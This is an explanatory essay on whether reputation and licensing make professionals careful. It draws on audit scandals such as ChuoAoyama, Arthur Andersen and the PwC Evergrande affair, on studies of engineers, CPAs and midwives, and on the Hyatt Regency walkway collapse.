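Clients sometimes leave an audit firm after a scandal, even where investors hardly ever sue auditors. The clearest case is Japan, where PwC's affiliate lost nearly a quarter of its listed clients in 2006. There is much less evidence that the prospect of such losses makes firms careful beforehand. The partner in charge of an audit may have more to lose from upsetting the client than from a scandal. Large companies also have few other firms to turn to, and a firm with a good reputation can have a reason to hide an old mistake.

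### Why researchers look outside the United States

If the share prices of an auditor's other clients fall after a failed audit, the firm's reputation may have suffered because investors have lost trust in the accounts it approved. But investors may also fear that the firm, after paying for this failure, will have too little money left to compensate them for the next one, which is not damage to its reputation.

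The *StoneRidge* ruling changed the threat of lawsuits but not auditors' reputations. To study reputation, researchers need a scandal that damages an auditor's reputation in a country where lawsuits against auditors hardly matter. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) studies one in Japan, where investors had almost no chance of winning money from an auditor. Japanese auditors still faced other legal threats, though. In this case, prosecutors charged auditors with crimes and the regulator stopped the firm from working.

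### The fall of ChuoAoyama

ChuoAoyama was one of Japan's four largest audit firms and belonged to PwC's international network. It was formed in 2000, when Chuo, which had 310 partners, merged with Aoyama, which had 37. Chuo had been the auditor in three earlier accounting scandals.

Kanebo, a large cosmetics company, dropped its longtime auditor, ChuoAoyama, in July 2004 while investigating its own accounts. In April 2005 Kanebo announced that it had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years, having left 14 struggling subsidiaries out of the group's accounts. That July the authorities arrested three former Kanebo executives and searched ChuoAoyama's offices. By October prosecutors had indicted three of the firm's auditors, who pleaded guilty the following March.

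PwC sent senior auditors from Britain and the United States to reform ChuoAoyama. It also considered setting up a smaller Japanese firm with higher standards, but ChuoAoyama's leaders resisted this as too drastic. On 10 May 2006, Japan's Financial Services Agency ordered ChuoAoyama to suspend most of its audit work for two months from 1 July. The financial world had expected a modest fine. PwC then went ahead with the new firm, Aarata, which took a small group of clients that included Sony and Toyota. The rest of ChuoAoyama reopened in September under the name Misuzu.

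In December 2006, serious accounting irregularities came to light at Nikko Cordial, another client. PwC announced in February 2007 that Misuzu would close, and the firm closed that July.

### Who left, and when

The gap of seven months between the suspension and the Nikko Cordial scandal is what makes the case useful. Clients who left in the middle of 2006 were leaving a firm that most people expected to survive. Skinner and Srinivasan counted the listed clients of ChuoAoyama and its two successors:

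| Financial year (most end in March) | Listed clients | Share changing auditor | Share changing auditor at the other large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 471 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2005–06 | 469 | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 2006–07 | 362 | 23.7% | 1.2% |
| 2007–08 | 75 | 92.5% | 1.9% |

A move to Misuzu or Aarata does not count as a change of auditor in this table. Misuzu's closure explains the last row, so the 23.7% for 2006–07 is the relevant figure for reputation. After adjusting for differences between companies, Skinner and Srinivasan estimate that being a ChuoAoyama client that year raised the chance of changing auditor by 23 percentage points.

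There is little sign that clients left because they expected the firm to close. Almost all the departures came between May and July 2006, and then nobody left until after the Nikko Cordial news. ChuoAoyama's partners weren't leaving during this time. Clients also weren't just following their audit partners to new firms. In Japan partners sign audit reports in their own names, and none of the companies that left PwC's network in 2006 had the same partner sign before and after the move. When Misuzu closed the next year, between 27% and 53% of the companies that moved to other firms kept at least one signing partner.

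Companies were more likely to leave if they were larger or if their share price was high relative to the value of their assets, which usually means that investors expect growth. They were less likely to leave if their president or chairman was among the ten biggest shareholders. Skinner and Srinivasan read this as a sign that the companies that most needed a trustworthy audit were the ones that left. But riskier companies and more complex ones should also need better audits, and they were no more likely to leave in the main analysis. Rival audit firms were also short of staff and may have preferred to take on the biggest clients, which could explain why larger companies were more likely to leave.

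The bigger doubt is whether the clients were reacting to the scandal or to the suspension. Kanebo published the size of the fraud in April 2005. Most companies could still have changed auditor at their annual meetings that June, but almost none did. The arrests came after those meetings, so June 2006 was the first regular opportunity to react to them. By then, the suspension had already forced clients to think about finding another auditor. Of the 453 clients whose choices Skinner and Srinivasan could date, 199 hired a temporary replacement and then came back. For a company already paying to bring in a new firm, keeping that firm would have been fairly cheap. Skinner and Srinivasan accept that they cannot be sure why clients left. They read the official notices of 40 companies that changed auditor and found either no reason or a standard sentence about the suspension.

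So Japanese clients may punish an audit firm mainly after a regulator has done so, whereas the American clients in Kedia and colleagues' study reacted to private lawsuits but not to SEC actions.

Share prices are less informative. Skinner and Srinivasan looked at eleven dates on which bad news about ChuoAoyama came out, and found that its clients' shares underperformed the market by an average of only 0.15% a day around those dates. Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, used a simpler method and fewer dates and found significant falls, as well as smaller falls among the clients of the other large Japanese firms. *Global Audit Firm Networks and Their Reputation Risk* reports that the failure also reduced the share prices of US clients of PwC and of the other large networks. If investors came to distrust large auditors in general, a comparison with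 the rest of the market would understate the damage. One firm's failure would also hurt rivals that did nothing wrong, which would weaken each firm's own reason to be careful.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen's collapse is better known than ChuoAoyama's but harder to learn from. Andersen, then one of the world's five largest audit firms, had approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. On 10 January 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents about the audit. Prosecutors indicted the firm for obstruction of justice on 14 March, and it lost its business within months. The scandal led Congress to create the PCAOB and its inspections.

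Skinner and Srinivasan cite research finding that 95% of the clients who left Andersen did so after the indictment. By then they had to find another auditor whatever they thought of Andersen's work, so their leaving isn't evidence that its reputation mattered. Share prices in January, two months before the indictment, looked like better evidence.

Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell over the three days after it admitted the shredding. The 284 large and medium-sized American companies they studied lost about 2% of their value, or $37.1 million each, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002). That is about $10.5 billion in all. Clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost about 4%. This seemed to be good evidence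 that an auditor's reputation matters to investors, since they had the most reason to doubt that office's audits.

But Houston is also the centre of the American oil industry, and the price of oil fell sharply in the same few days. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, showed that the fall in oil prices and differences in the industries each firm audited made Andersen's clients do worse than its rivals' clients, and its Houston clients do worse than the rest. They also looked at two other dates in the Enron affair and found little evidence that reputation had an effect.

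Their explanation is more convincing for January, because it accounts for the Houston result as well as the average. It doesn't rule out a smaller loss of trust. Skinner and Srinivasan mention a study that found share-price falls among Andersen's clients outside the United States. *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* (Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou, 2006) also found share-price losses around the indictment. But by the time of the indictment in March, investors also had to allow for the cost of changing auditor and for the fact that a failing firm would never pay a claim.

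Clients' behaviour after the collapse is a little more informative. Some followed their Andersen team to its new firm, while others cut all ties. Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007), in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, found that companies were more likely to cut ties if they had greater agency concerns, meaning that shareholders had more reason to worry that managers would put their own interests first. Presumably, keeping the old team would not have reassured these companies' investors.

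### KPMG in Germany

German law let investors sue auditors but capped damages at fairly low amounts, so Germany is nearly as good a place as Japan to study the effect of reputation on auditors. ComROAD, a German maker of vehicle navigation devices, was worth 1.2 billion euros at its peak. Accountancy Age's *KPMG dragged into German fraud* (2002) reports that between 63% and 97% of ComROAD's turnover from 1998 to 2000 had come through a Hong Kong company that apparently did not exist. KPMG had approved the accounts for all three years. It withdrew those opinions and resigned in February 2002.

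In *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008) found that the shares of KPMG's other German clients fell 3% around the events of the scandal, after adjusting for market movements. The falls were larger for companies likely to need a high-quality audit. More clients than usual also left KPMG that year, most of them small and recently listed, like ComROAD.

Those are also the clients a nervous auditor would want to drop. Skinner and Srinivasan point out that KPMG may have been getting rid of risky companies, in which case the departures would reflect the auditor's caution rather than the clients' distrust. The Japanese evidence is better on this point, since ChuoAoyama was desperate to keep its business and the clients who left tended to be large.

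According to Skinner and Srinivasan, Clive Lennox studied British audit failures between 1987 and 1994 and found that companies generally kept their auditor after it had failed in its audit of another company.

### PwC and Evergrande

PwC has more recently had a similar crisis in China. In 2024 mainland regulators suspended its Chinese firm for six months and fined it a record 441 million yuan over its audits of Evergrande, a property developer that later collapsed, according to RTHK (2026). PwC has lost mainland clients over the affair (Umesh, 2026, *PwC Hong Kong partners to miss payouts after Evergrande-linked sanction*). Some of them may have had little choice but to leave. ChuoAoyama's two-month suspension began after most companies had finished their annual reports, so clients could wait for it to end, but a six-month suspension is much harder to wait out.

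PwC's reputation has since become almost impossible to separate from its legal problems. In April 2026 its Hong Kong firm agreed to pay HK$1.3 billion ($166 million), of which HK$1 billion was compensation for Evergrande's minority shareholders and HK$300 million was a fine. The firm did not admit liability in the compensation agreement. The city's audit regulator, the AFRC, also restricted the firm's practice for six months and fined two former partners. Evergrande's liquidators challenged the compensation agreement in court in August, according to MinterEllison (2026).

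Evergrande's liquidators are also suing PwC's firms in Hong Kong and on the mainland for about 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion). In August a Hong Kong judge refused to release PwC International, which coordinates the global network, from the lawsuit (China Economic Review, *PwC to face trial relating to Evergrande collapse*, 2026). *China Evergrande's Liquidation Prompts Some PwC Partners to Weigh Shielding Assets* (Luo, Liu and Wong, 2026) quotes interviews with partners who were looking for ways to protect their savings, including one who had considered divorce. A client that leaves PwC now might doubt the quality of its audits, or might only doubt that the firm can pay damages.

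### Does the fear of losing clients prevent bad audits?

All of this evidence concerns what clients and investors do after a failure. DeAngelo's argument that a firm's future profits act as a bond also requires the firm to foresee the loss and check more carefully because of it. Departing clients and falling share prices show that a penalty exists, but they don't show whether it makes firms more careful.

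To test whether this fear makes auditors more careful, researchers would need a case in which clients became more willing to leave a bad auditor while the law stayed the same, and a measure of errors in later audits. Japan after 2006 offered an opportunity, because the other large firms had just seen ChuoAoyama lose nearly a quarter of its clients and had good reason to fear the same. The main studies of the case followed ChuoAoyama's clients and their share prices, but did not examine whether its rivals' audits improved.

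PwC plainly cared about its reputation. Its chief executive, Samuel DiPiazza, later said of Misuzu that "we gave up a major amount of businesses" to protect quality. But PwC took these steps after the Kanebo fraud had come out, and Chuo's three earlier scandals hadn't led to similar reforms. Before Enron, Andersen had paid $354 million to settle cases over three other failed audits. These histories suggest that the fear of losing clients didn't reliably prevent bad audits, though they don't prove that it had no effect, because even a very careful firm with hundreds of clients will have some failures.

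Ehrmann and Prinz (*The auditing game*, 2023) go further and argue that the evidence does not support the reputation theory at all. They cite research showing that Andersen's clients had to restate their accounts about as often as the other large firms' clients did. If so, Andersen had been auditing about as well as the firms that survived, and better auditing might not have protected it much. But the restatement rates would also be similar if fear of losing clients kept all the large firms equally careful.

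Ehrmann and Prinz also examined 84 major accounting scandals. Regulators exposed about half of them, and investors, whistleblowers and journalists together exposed about a quarter. Auditors reported only about 11%, but that figure understates their work because it leaves out frauds they stopped before they became major scandals.

Their more persuasive argument is about who inside the firm bears the loss. Suppose a partner finds a problem in the accounts of a client that pays $5 million a year. Reporting it will lose the client, but overlooking it carries a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost the firm $200 million. The firm is better off if the partner reports the problem, because the expected cost of the scandal is $10 million. But if 500 partners share the loss equally, the scandal would cost this partner $400,000, which is an expected cost of only $20,000. Losing a major client could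 easily cost the partner more than that in pay and promotion.

The partner's calculation changes if failure also brings personal punishment, as it did for the ChuoAoyama auditors who went to court. Ehrmann and Prinz think that careers usually survive. After Andersen collapsed, three of the remaining four large firms hired most of its partners and staff, and Grant Thornton, a smaller rival, took on 60 partners and 500 staff. But very few of these people can have worked on Enron. Their new jobs show that people from a disgraced firm can find work elsewhere, but not what happens to the partner responsible.

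The Big Four reacted to *StoneRidge* by becoming less cautious, although they had as much reputation to protect as before. This is also evidence against relying on reputation alone.

### Too few firms to choose from

Andersen's collapse left four large audit firms. In theory this could make them more careful, because each has more clients to lose. But a client can credibly threaten to leave only if it has somewhere better to go, and a multinational company needs an auditor with offices in many countries, so it has few firms to choose from.

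When the Japanese regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, it admitted that it was not sure every company could find a temporary auditor. For two months, 99 clients went without one, apparently without punishment. Japan's accountancy institute discouraged other firms from poaching clients. When Misuzu closed, Skinner and Srinivasan could trace only 49 of its last 303 clients to a smaller firm and could not find the next auditor of another 50. The remaining large firms gained most of the business without doing anything in particular to earn it.

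Murase, Numata and Takeda, in *REPUTATION OF LOW-QUALITY BIG 4 AND NON-BIG 4 AUDITORS*, also studied where the clients went. Clients more concerned about reputation tended to leave Misuzu, but the results suggest that sensitivity to auditors' reputations declined after the firm collapsed. A shortage of large firms would be an obvious reason, but there could be others.

EY's experience in Germany suggests that a large firm can survive a scandal without losing its most valuable business. EY audited Wirecard, a payments company that collapsed in 2020 after a huge fraud. EY said it had been unable to see through the deception, but a KPMG specialist who investigated the company told a parliamentary committee that his team had mostly used standard audit steps, such as asking third parties for confirmation. Yet according to Ehrmann and Prinz, the number of EY's important audit clients rose in 2021.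 They suggest that some managers may even prefer an accommodating auditor. That is possible, but companies often agree to change auditor long before the change takes effect, so some of these clients may have chosen EY before the scandal.

### When a good name is a reason to hide mistakes

Concern for reputation can also make an auditor less honest. In Carlos Corona and Ramandeep Randhawa's 2010 model, summarised in INFORMS's *Lingering Lessons of Enron Fiasco* (2010), a manager misstates the accounts slightly and the auditor misses it or lets it pass. The next year, the auditor can't report the problem without revealing the earlier failure. The manager knows this and misstates the accounts by more. Each year the auditor stays silent, the fraud grows and becomes more embarrassing to admit.

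A better reputation can give an audit firm more reason to hide an old error. Suppose admitting the error would cost a firm 40% of the value of its reputation, while hiding it would carry a 25% chance of being found out and losing all of that value. A firm whose reputation is worth $50 million would lose $20 million by admitting the error and $12.5 million on average by hiding it, so hiding it would save $7.5 million on average. For a firm whose reputation is worth $100 million, the saving would be $15 million.

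If the chance of discovery rose above 40%, the result would reverse, and the firm with more to lose would have the stronger reason to confess. So in this example, reputation encourages honesty only when someone else is likely enough to find the error. Andersen may have shredded documents to protect its reputation, but it also had lawsuits and prosecutors to fear. KPMG did the opposite in Germany, withdrawing three years of audit opinions on ComROAD.

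Corona and Randhawa use the model to consider whether the law should limit how long an auditor can keep the same client. A new firm has no earlier opinions to defend, so it loses nothing by reporting what its predecessor missed. But it knows less about the company and may overlook problems as a result.

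## Does requiring a licence improve the quality of professional work?

Licensing can make work safer when it brings basic training to an untrained occupation, as it seems to have done for American midwives a century ago. Adding requirements to an existing licence appears to do much less. In engineering, even a prominent supporter of licensing accepts that there are not yet statistics to prove it improves safety. Almost all the research concerns what people must do to get a licence, so it provides little evidence on whether the fear of losing one makes them more careful.

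### Getting a licence and keeping it

An American engineer who wants a licence needs an accredited degree, four years of experience and passes in two examinations. These requirements can improve quality by keeping weak candidates out and by teaching the rest. But an engineer who later checks drawings carelessly still meets them, so the only part of licensing that gives an incentive to take care is the threat of discipline.

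That incentive can be very small. Suppose losing a licence would cost a reviewer $1 million in future earnings, and the licensing board revokes the licence in only one of every thousand cases where a reviewer misses something. In the earlier example, ten extra hours of checking cost $2,000 and cut the chance of a miss from 5% to 3%. Those hours would reduce the reviewer's expected loss by only $20 (0.02 × 0.001 × $1,000,000). For the reviewer to break even, the board would have to revoke the licence for one miss in ten.

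If entry rules keep competitors out and raise earnings, professionals have more income to lose with their licence, which can make them more careful. But they may also have less reason to do good work when they face less competition.

Researchers mostly study entry requirements because these change on known dates that differ between states, which suits difference-in-differences analysis. Discipline is harder to study because boards punish people who have already done something wrong, so a simple comparison of punished and unpunished professionals can't separate the effect of the punishment from the differences that led to it.

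### What the study of American engineers measured

Wyoming passed the first American engineering licence law in 1907, after engineers there complained that unqualified water speculators were using their title. Other states followed, but most engineers still don't hold a licence. In 2012, 31% of civil engineers had one, compared with 9% of electrical engineers and 9% of industrial engineers.

In *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market*, Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2018) examined these three groups from 2001 to 2012. They scored each state's requirements for education, experience, examinations and continuing education, and compared the scores with engineers' pay and hours in a large census survey. Hourly pay was about 2% higher in the strictest states. After adjusting for the engineers' characteristics and for lasting differences between states, the gap shrank to 0.7%, with a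 margin of error from about −2% to +4%. Weekly hours were 0.9% higher, which was also statistically insignificant. The study didn't test whether stricter rules reduced the number of working engineers.

The effect on licence holders could be larger than these results suggest, because the survey recorded which state engineers worked in but not whether they were licensed. If strict rules raised licence holders' pay by 10% and left everyone else's unchanged, the average electrical engineer's pay would rise by only 0.9%. The rules also changed little during the period, so there was little variation to learn from.

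Only Ohio and Arkansas introduced a compulsory professional exam in these years, and the adjusted estimate implies that engineers' pay then fell by about 10%. An exam that keeps people out should raise pay if it has any effect, so some other change in those two states is a more likely cause of the fall.

Hur and colleagues did not measure structural failures, injuries or design errors, so their study can't show whether licences make engineering safer. It is still relevant to how much the threat of discipline matters to engineers. If a licence adds little to pay and plenty of engineering jobs don't require one, many engineers could lose theirs and still earn a living, unlike doctors or engineers whose business depends on sealing designs.

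Stuart Walesh, an engineer who campaigns for wider licensing, thinks researchers could show statistically that letting engineers work without a licence leads to unnecessary deaths and injuries. But he accepts in *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* (Machine Design, 2022) that such a demonstration "has yet to happen". Whether engineering licences prevent harm is therefore an open question.

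### The industrial exemption

Many American engineers can work without a licence because of what is often called the industrial exemption. It lets manufacturers, utilities and other companies employ unlicensed engineers without putting a licensed one in charge, and the company is liable for their mistakes. Companies began campaigning for the exemption in about 1940. According to Machine Design, every state except Arkansas and Oklahoma now has it.

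Walesh points out that organisations exempt from licensing rules were responsible for many well-known disasters, from the Ford Pinto fires to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but this doesn't show that the exemption caused them. Only about 9% of electrical engineers hold a licence, so even if licences made no difference, we would expect unlicensed engineers to be responsible for roughly nine in ten electrical failures.

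Comparing failure rates would be better than counting disasters, but exempt and licensed engineers do different work. Exempt companies design aircraft and cars, which travel fast and are made in large numbers. Licensed engineers are more likely to design buildings and bridges, each for a particular site. Regulators also check aircraft and buildings in different ways. A higher death rate from exempt products might therefore reflect the products, the regulators or the lack of a licence requirement.

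Gas companies may offer a fairer test. After gas fires in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that about 30 states end the licensing exemption that it thought had contributed to the accident. Several have done so or are considering it. Researchers could compare the same kind of work before and after the change, and between states that have and haven't made it. Because major gas accidents are rare, researchers would probably need to count smaller leaks or errors in plans.

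### A fifth year of study for accountants

Studies of accountants come closer to measuring quality. American accountants need a certified public accountant (CPA) licence to sign audit opinions. Candidates used to need 120 credit hours of college study, or about four years. Florida raised this to 150 hours in 1983, and the other states followed at different times.

In *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, Barrios (2021) found that the 150-hour rule cut the number of first-time CPA exam candidates by about 15%. The number who passed all four sections at one sitting fell by 10%, and the number who failed all four fell by 14%. The difference between these declines could be due to chance, so the rule seems to have discouraged strong and weak candidates about equally.

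The pass rate is misleading here. In the raw figures, 17% of candidates passed everything at once under the rule, compared with 16% without it, although fewer such candidates came forward. The share rose only because the number of weak candidates fell even more, and many of those would never have qualified anyway.

Barrios also used online résumés to follow the careers of 17,592 CPAs in 11 states, comparing people of the same sex who started work in the same year. Those who qualified under the new rule were not promoted or made partner any sooner, and did not stay longer at their firms. The estimated effect on time spent in public accounting ranged from 71 days less to 217 days more. People with master's degrees were promoted faster, which suggests that the résumés were accurate enough to reveal a real difference.

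However, promotion is an imperfect measure of diligence, because accountants may be promoted for bringing in business rather than for finding errors in clients' accounts. Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter (2024), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, looked at misconduct instead. Accountants who qualified under the 150-hour rule committed both minor offences, such as not paying dues, and serious ones, such as fraud or negligence in preparing accounts, as often as those who had qualified before it. But state boards discipline so few accountants that a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

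The rule was also a weak form of training, because most states let candidates spend the extra year on almost any subject. It seems to have selected people partly by whether they could afford another year at college. The number of new Black and Hispanic CPAs fell by 26%, compared with 14% for other groups, and the falls were concentrated in states that offered the least financial aid. A year of supervised auditing might have had a better effect on quality. Researchers may be able to test this, because Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants* describes new routes to the licence that let experience replace some of the college credits.

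### Midwives and deaths in childbirth

The accountants' rule tightened an existing licence. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) examines what happened when licences were introduced for American midwives between 1900 and 1940. At the start of that period, anyone could work as a midwife in most states. Women usually gave birth at home with one doctor or midwife, so the outcome depended much more on a single person than it does in a modern hospital.

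During those years 22 states began requiring a licence, and 18 of them have figures from before and after the change. The estimates below adjust for many differences between states, including separate long-term trends:

| Deaths | Estimated change after licensing | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All maternal deaths | −7% | −12% to −3% |
| From childbed fever, an infection | −8% | −15% to −1% |
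| From other complications of pregnancy and birth | −7% | −11% to −3% |
| Mothers in cities | −9% | −15% to −1% |
| Mothers elsewhere | −4% | −8% to +2% |

On average, about 648 mothers died per 100,000 births, so a 7% fall would mean about 45 fewer deaths. If midwives attended 40% of births, as they did before the First World War, deaths among their patients must have fallen by about 18%.

Several checks support the result. Maternal deaths weren't already falling faster in these states before they introduced licences. Deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth did not change significantly, although they should have fallen if the cause had been a general improvement in hygiene.

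The size of the effect is harder to explain in later years. By 1935 midwives attended only 11% to 13% of births. If licensing was still cutting all maternal deaths by 6%, about the average estimate for the years after 1919, it must have prevented nearly half the deaths among midwives' patients. That is possible, since many of these women had previously relied on untrained helpers, but it would be a surprisingly large effect for a short course of instruction.

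Even the least demanding laws seem to have reduced maternal deaths by about 5%. In eight of the 18 states, a midwife could get a licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. The training emphasised cleanliness, not interfering in normal births and recognising when to call a doctor. Requiring a diploma from a school of midwifery may have helped more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

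A licence did not guarantee safe care, though. Most states licensed doctors by 1900, yet studies at the time found that mothers died more often when attended by a doctor than by a trained midwife. Doctors may have seen more of the difficult births, but they also overused forceps and carried infections from other patients. Safety probably depended on whether training taught people to avoid the mistakes that killed patients.

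Anderson and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies of stricter rules in professions that already had licences. Air Force recruits from states with the toughest rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, and basic dental care seemed to cost more in those states. Requiring modern nurse-midwives to work under a doctor's supervision did not improve babies' health. The first requirement may bring most of the benefit because it deals with basic incompetence, which is much less common by the time later requirements are added.

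### Home repairs and online reviews

Customers' opinions of licensed work are also relevant, though a poor guide to safety. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) studied an online platform where people hire professionals for home improvements. According to JLC's *Research*, an article for the building trade, the data covered more than a million requests in 2015, across hundreds of kinds of job.

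The platform displayed professionals' licences after checking them, and the date on which a licence appeared varied for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. The researchers could therefore test whether a visible licence made customers more likely to hire someone. Seeing a licence made little difference compared with prices and reviews. In states and occupations with stricter licensing, fewer professionals competed for each job and prices were higher. But customers did not give better ratings, and they were no more likely to use the platform again.

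A customer can tell whether an electrician arrived on time and whether the lights work, but not whether the wiring behind the wall will start a fire in ten years. The main argument for licensing is that it protects people from faults they can't see, and ratings given soon after the job can't show whether it does. The results suggest that strict rules bring little benefit for the parts of a job that customers can judge. In the final version of the study, Farronato and colleagues (2024) report some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes, so reviews may already give customers some of the assurance that licences once did.

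### How often do boards punish their members?

Only about 0.5% of CPAs face disciplinary action during their career, according to Sutherland and colleagues. Over a 40-year career, that is about one CPA in 8,000 each year. Discipline for careless reviewing is even rarer, because these figures include people who failed to pay their dues or complete their continuing education.

The low rate doesn't prove that discipline is useless. Perhaps few accountants deserve punishment, or perhaps the threat of it works so well that boards rarely have to punish anyone. But boards, like courts, can punish only the carelessness that someone discovers.

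Discipline can also improve quality by removing bad practitioners, even if it deters nobody else. If the worst 0.5% of accountants each made ten times as many errors as an ordinary accountant, replacing all of them with ordinary accountants would cut total errors by about 4%. The gain would be smaller in practice because boards don't find everyone in this group and many punishments stop short of removal. Studdert and colleagues found that most doctors with long records of malpractice payments also keep working.

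None of these studies tests whether discipline changes how people work. The closest evidence is that licensing midwives seems to have saved more lives in cities, where officials reportedly enforced the law more strictly. However, this difference could easily be due to chance, and enforcement included stopping unlicensed midwives as well as punishing licensed ones.

The midwifery laws also banned particular acts, such as using forceps or giving drugs. In the 1920s an instructor in North Carolina repeatedly warned midwives that they could face prosecution for doing internal examinations. Such bans are much easier to enforce than a general duty to be careful, because a witness can say whether a midwife used forceps but not whether an engineer thought hard enough about a calculation.

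A proper test would need discipline to change while entry rules stayed the same. If some states gave their boards more investigators, for example, researchers could compare errors there with errors in other states. They would have to find the errors independently of the boards, because a board with more investigators will uncover more misconduct.

### The professional bodies' case

In *The Truth About Professional Licensing* (Bowman, 2022), the National Society of Professional Engineers argues that lawsuits and insurance pay people only after a structure has collapsed, whereas the education, exams and experience required for a licence are supposed to prevent the collapse. If a licensed engineer still proves incompetent, the licensing board can take the licence away. The society also argues that clients can't judge an engineer's skill from online reviews, and that continuing education keeps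 engineers up to date as building codes change.

The argument about prevention is reasonable, and the evidence on midwives shows that it can be right. But we can't infer much from the untrained midwives of 1900 about engineers who already have degrees and whose employers can check their work. To apply the result to engineering, we would need to know that unlicensed engineers often make serious mistakes that the licensing requirements would have taught them to avoid.

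Bowman's evidence doesn't show whether licences improve the quality of work. In one poll, 75% of voters said it was important to ensure that engineers and similar professionals are qualified, but that shows only that voters want competent professionals. A study that the professional bodies commissioned found that licences raise wages by 6.5% on average. Better work could explain the higher wages, but so could reduced competition, which would leave customers worse off.

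Bowman also blames the Texas power failures of February 2021 on the state's loosening of its licensing standards more than two decades earlier. But Hur and colleagues list Texas among the six states with the strictest requirements for engineers in 2009. Bowman's own account emphasises that Texas had no agency to make energy companies update their equipment, and an engineer's licence would not have given anyone that power.

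## Does an engineer's seal mean that the design was checked?

A seal shows that a licensed engineer has accepted legal responsibility for a design, but it doesn't prove that anyone checked it. Engineers sealed documents approving the Kansas City hotel walkways that fell in 1981 and the Florida footbridge that fell in 2018, but no reviewer had properly checked the connections that failed. Before the Massachusetts gas explosions of 2018, two licensed engineers approved the plans without going through every step, and the law did not require a seal.

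### What a seal certifies

Like an audit partner's signature, an engineer's seal ties the work to one person. The duty behind the seal is called responsible charge. *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes it as the degree of control that an engineer must keep over engineering decisions. The engineer may make those decisions personally or supervise others who do. An engineer who seals the plans takes responsibility for their accuracy and completeness, according to NCEES, the national council of engineering licensing boards.

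The person who seals a design may also have led the work on it, so a designer's seal doesn't show that anyone else checked it. Independent peer review is a separate step, in which another firm examines the design. For unusual bridges, Florida expects the reviewer to repeat the analysis by a different method and then seal a letter certifying the result.

A sealed drawing looks the same whether the engineer studied it for a week or stamped it unread. To find out whether the engineer checked the design, a licensing board has to examine the calculations and the firm's records, or question the staff, and it may have no reason to do so until something collapses.

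A board doesn't have to prove that the carelessness caused any harm, though. After the Kansas City collapse, the engineers argued that they could not be disciplined for designing the walkways' steel rods badly, because the rods had not broken. *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014), written by an engineer and lawyer, explains that the court rejected this argument because causation is irrelevant in a disciplinary case, unlike in a negligence lawsuit. A board could therefore punish an engineer for sealing unchecked work while the building is still standing. That would make punishment much more likely than if boards acted only after an accident, but only if the board looks for such cases.

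### The Hyatt Regency walkways

Three walkways hung from the atrium roof of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. On 17 July 1981 the second-floor and fourth-floor walkways, one directly above the other, fell into the crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982), the report of a federal investigation, records that the third-floor walkway hung from its own set of rods.

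In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof down through both walkways and supported each one directly. The steel fabricator, Havens, proposed twelve shorter rods, which were easier to assemble. Six would hold up the fourth-floor walkway, and the other six would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. The upper rods would carry the same total weight as the original rods, but the load on their connections to the fourth-floor walkway would double, because those connections would have to hold up both walkways.

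Those connections were already too weak. By one estimate that Rechtien cites, they could carry only 60% of the load the building code required. Doubling the load would have reduced this share to about 30%.

Nobody had designed the connections. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at the structural engineering firm GCE, testified that he had meant the fabricator, Havens, to do it. But his drawings left out the loads, and Havens took the drawings to mean that GCE had already finished the design.

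Havens said it telephoned GCE for approval of the new rods, but GCE denied receiving the call. Whether or not the call took place, the change also appeared in the shop drawings, the detailed drawings that a fabricator works from. GCE received 42 of these on 16 February 1979 and returned them ten days later with its review stamp, according to Texas A&M University's *The Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (2017). A technician had checked the sizes and materials, but neither Duncan nor his superior, Jack Gillum, had reviewed the drawings of the connection, although GCE's policy called for a detailed check of such connections. Duncan also assured the architects that the new connection was safe without doing the calculations.

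Gillum had held a Missouri licence since 1968, and his seal was on the structural plans. Duncan, who did the daily work under him, received his own Missouri licence on 27 February 1979, the day after the shop drawings went back. Responsible charge is supposed to work this way, with an experienced engineer supervising a newer one, but the supervision failed.

That October, part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction, which gave the engineers another chance to find the fault. The owner hired a different engineering firm to find the cause of the collapse, but its contract did not cover the rest of the design. The architect asked GCE to review the atrium, but a state commission later found that Gillum had not done the review and had misled the owner and architect about it. GCE testified that it had asked three times for someone to check the construction on site, and that the owner had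 not agreed because of the cost.

The Missouri licensing board filed its complaint in February 1984. After a 27-day hearing, the commission found grounds for discipline, and the board revoked Duncan's and Gillum's licences and the firm's certificate. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988). It held that Gillum was responsible for Duncan's errors because he had sealed the drawings, and that he was grossly negligent himself for sealing one structural drawing without reviewing it or making sure that someone else had. Gillum argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator, but the court held that custom could not override his legal duty.

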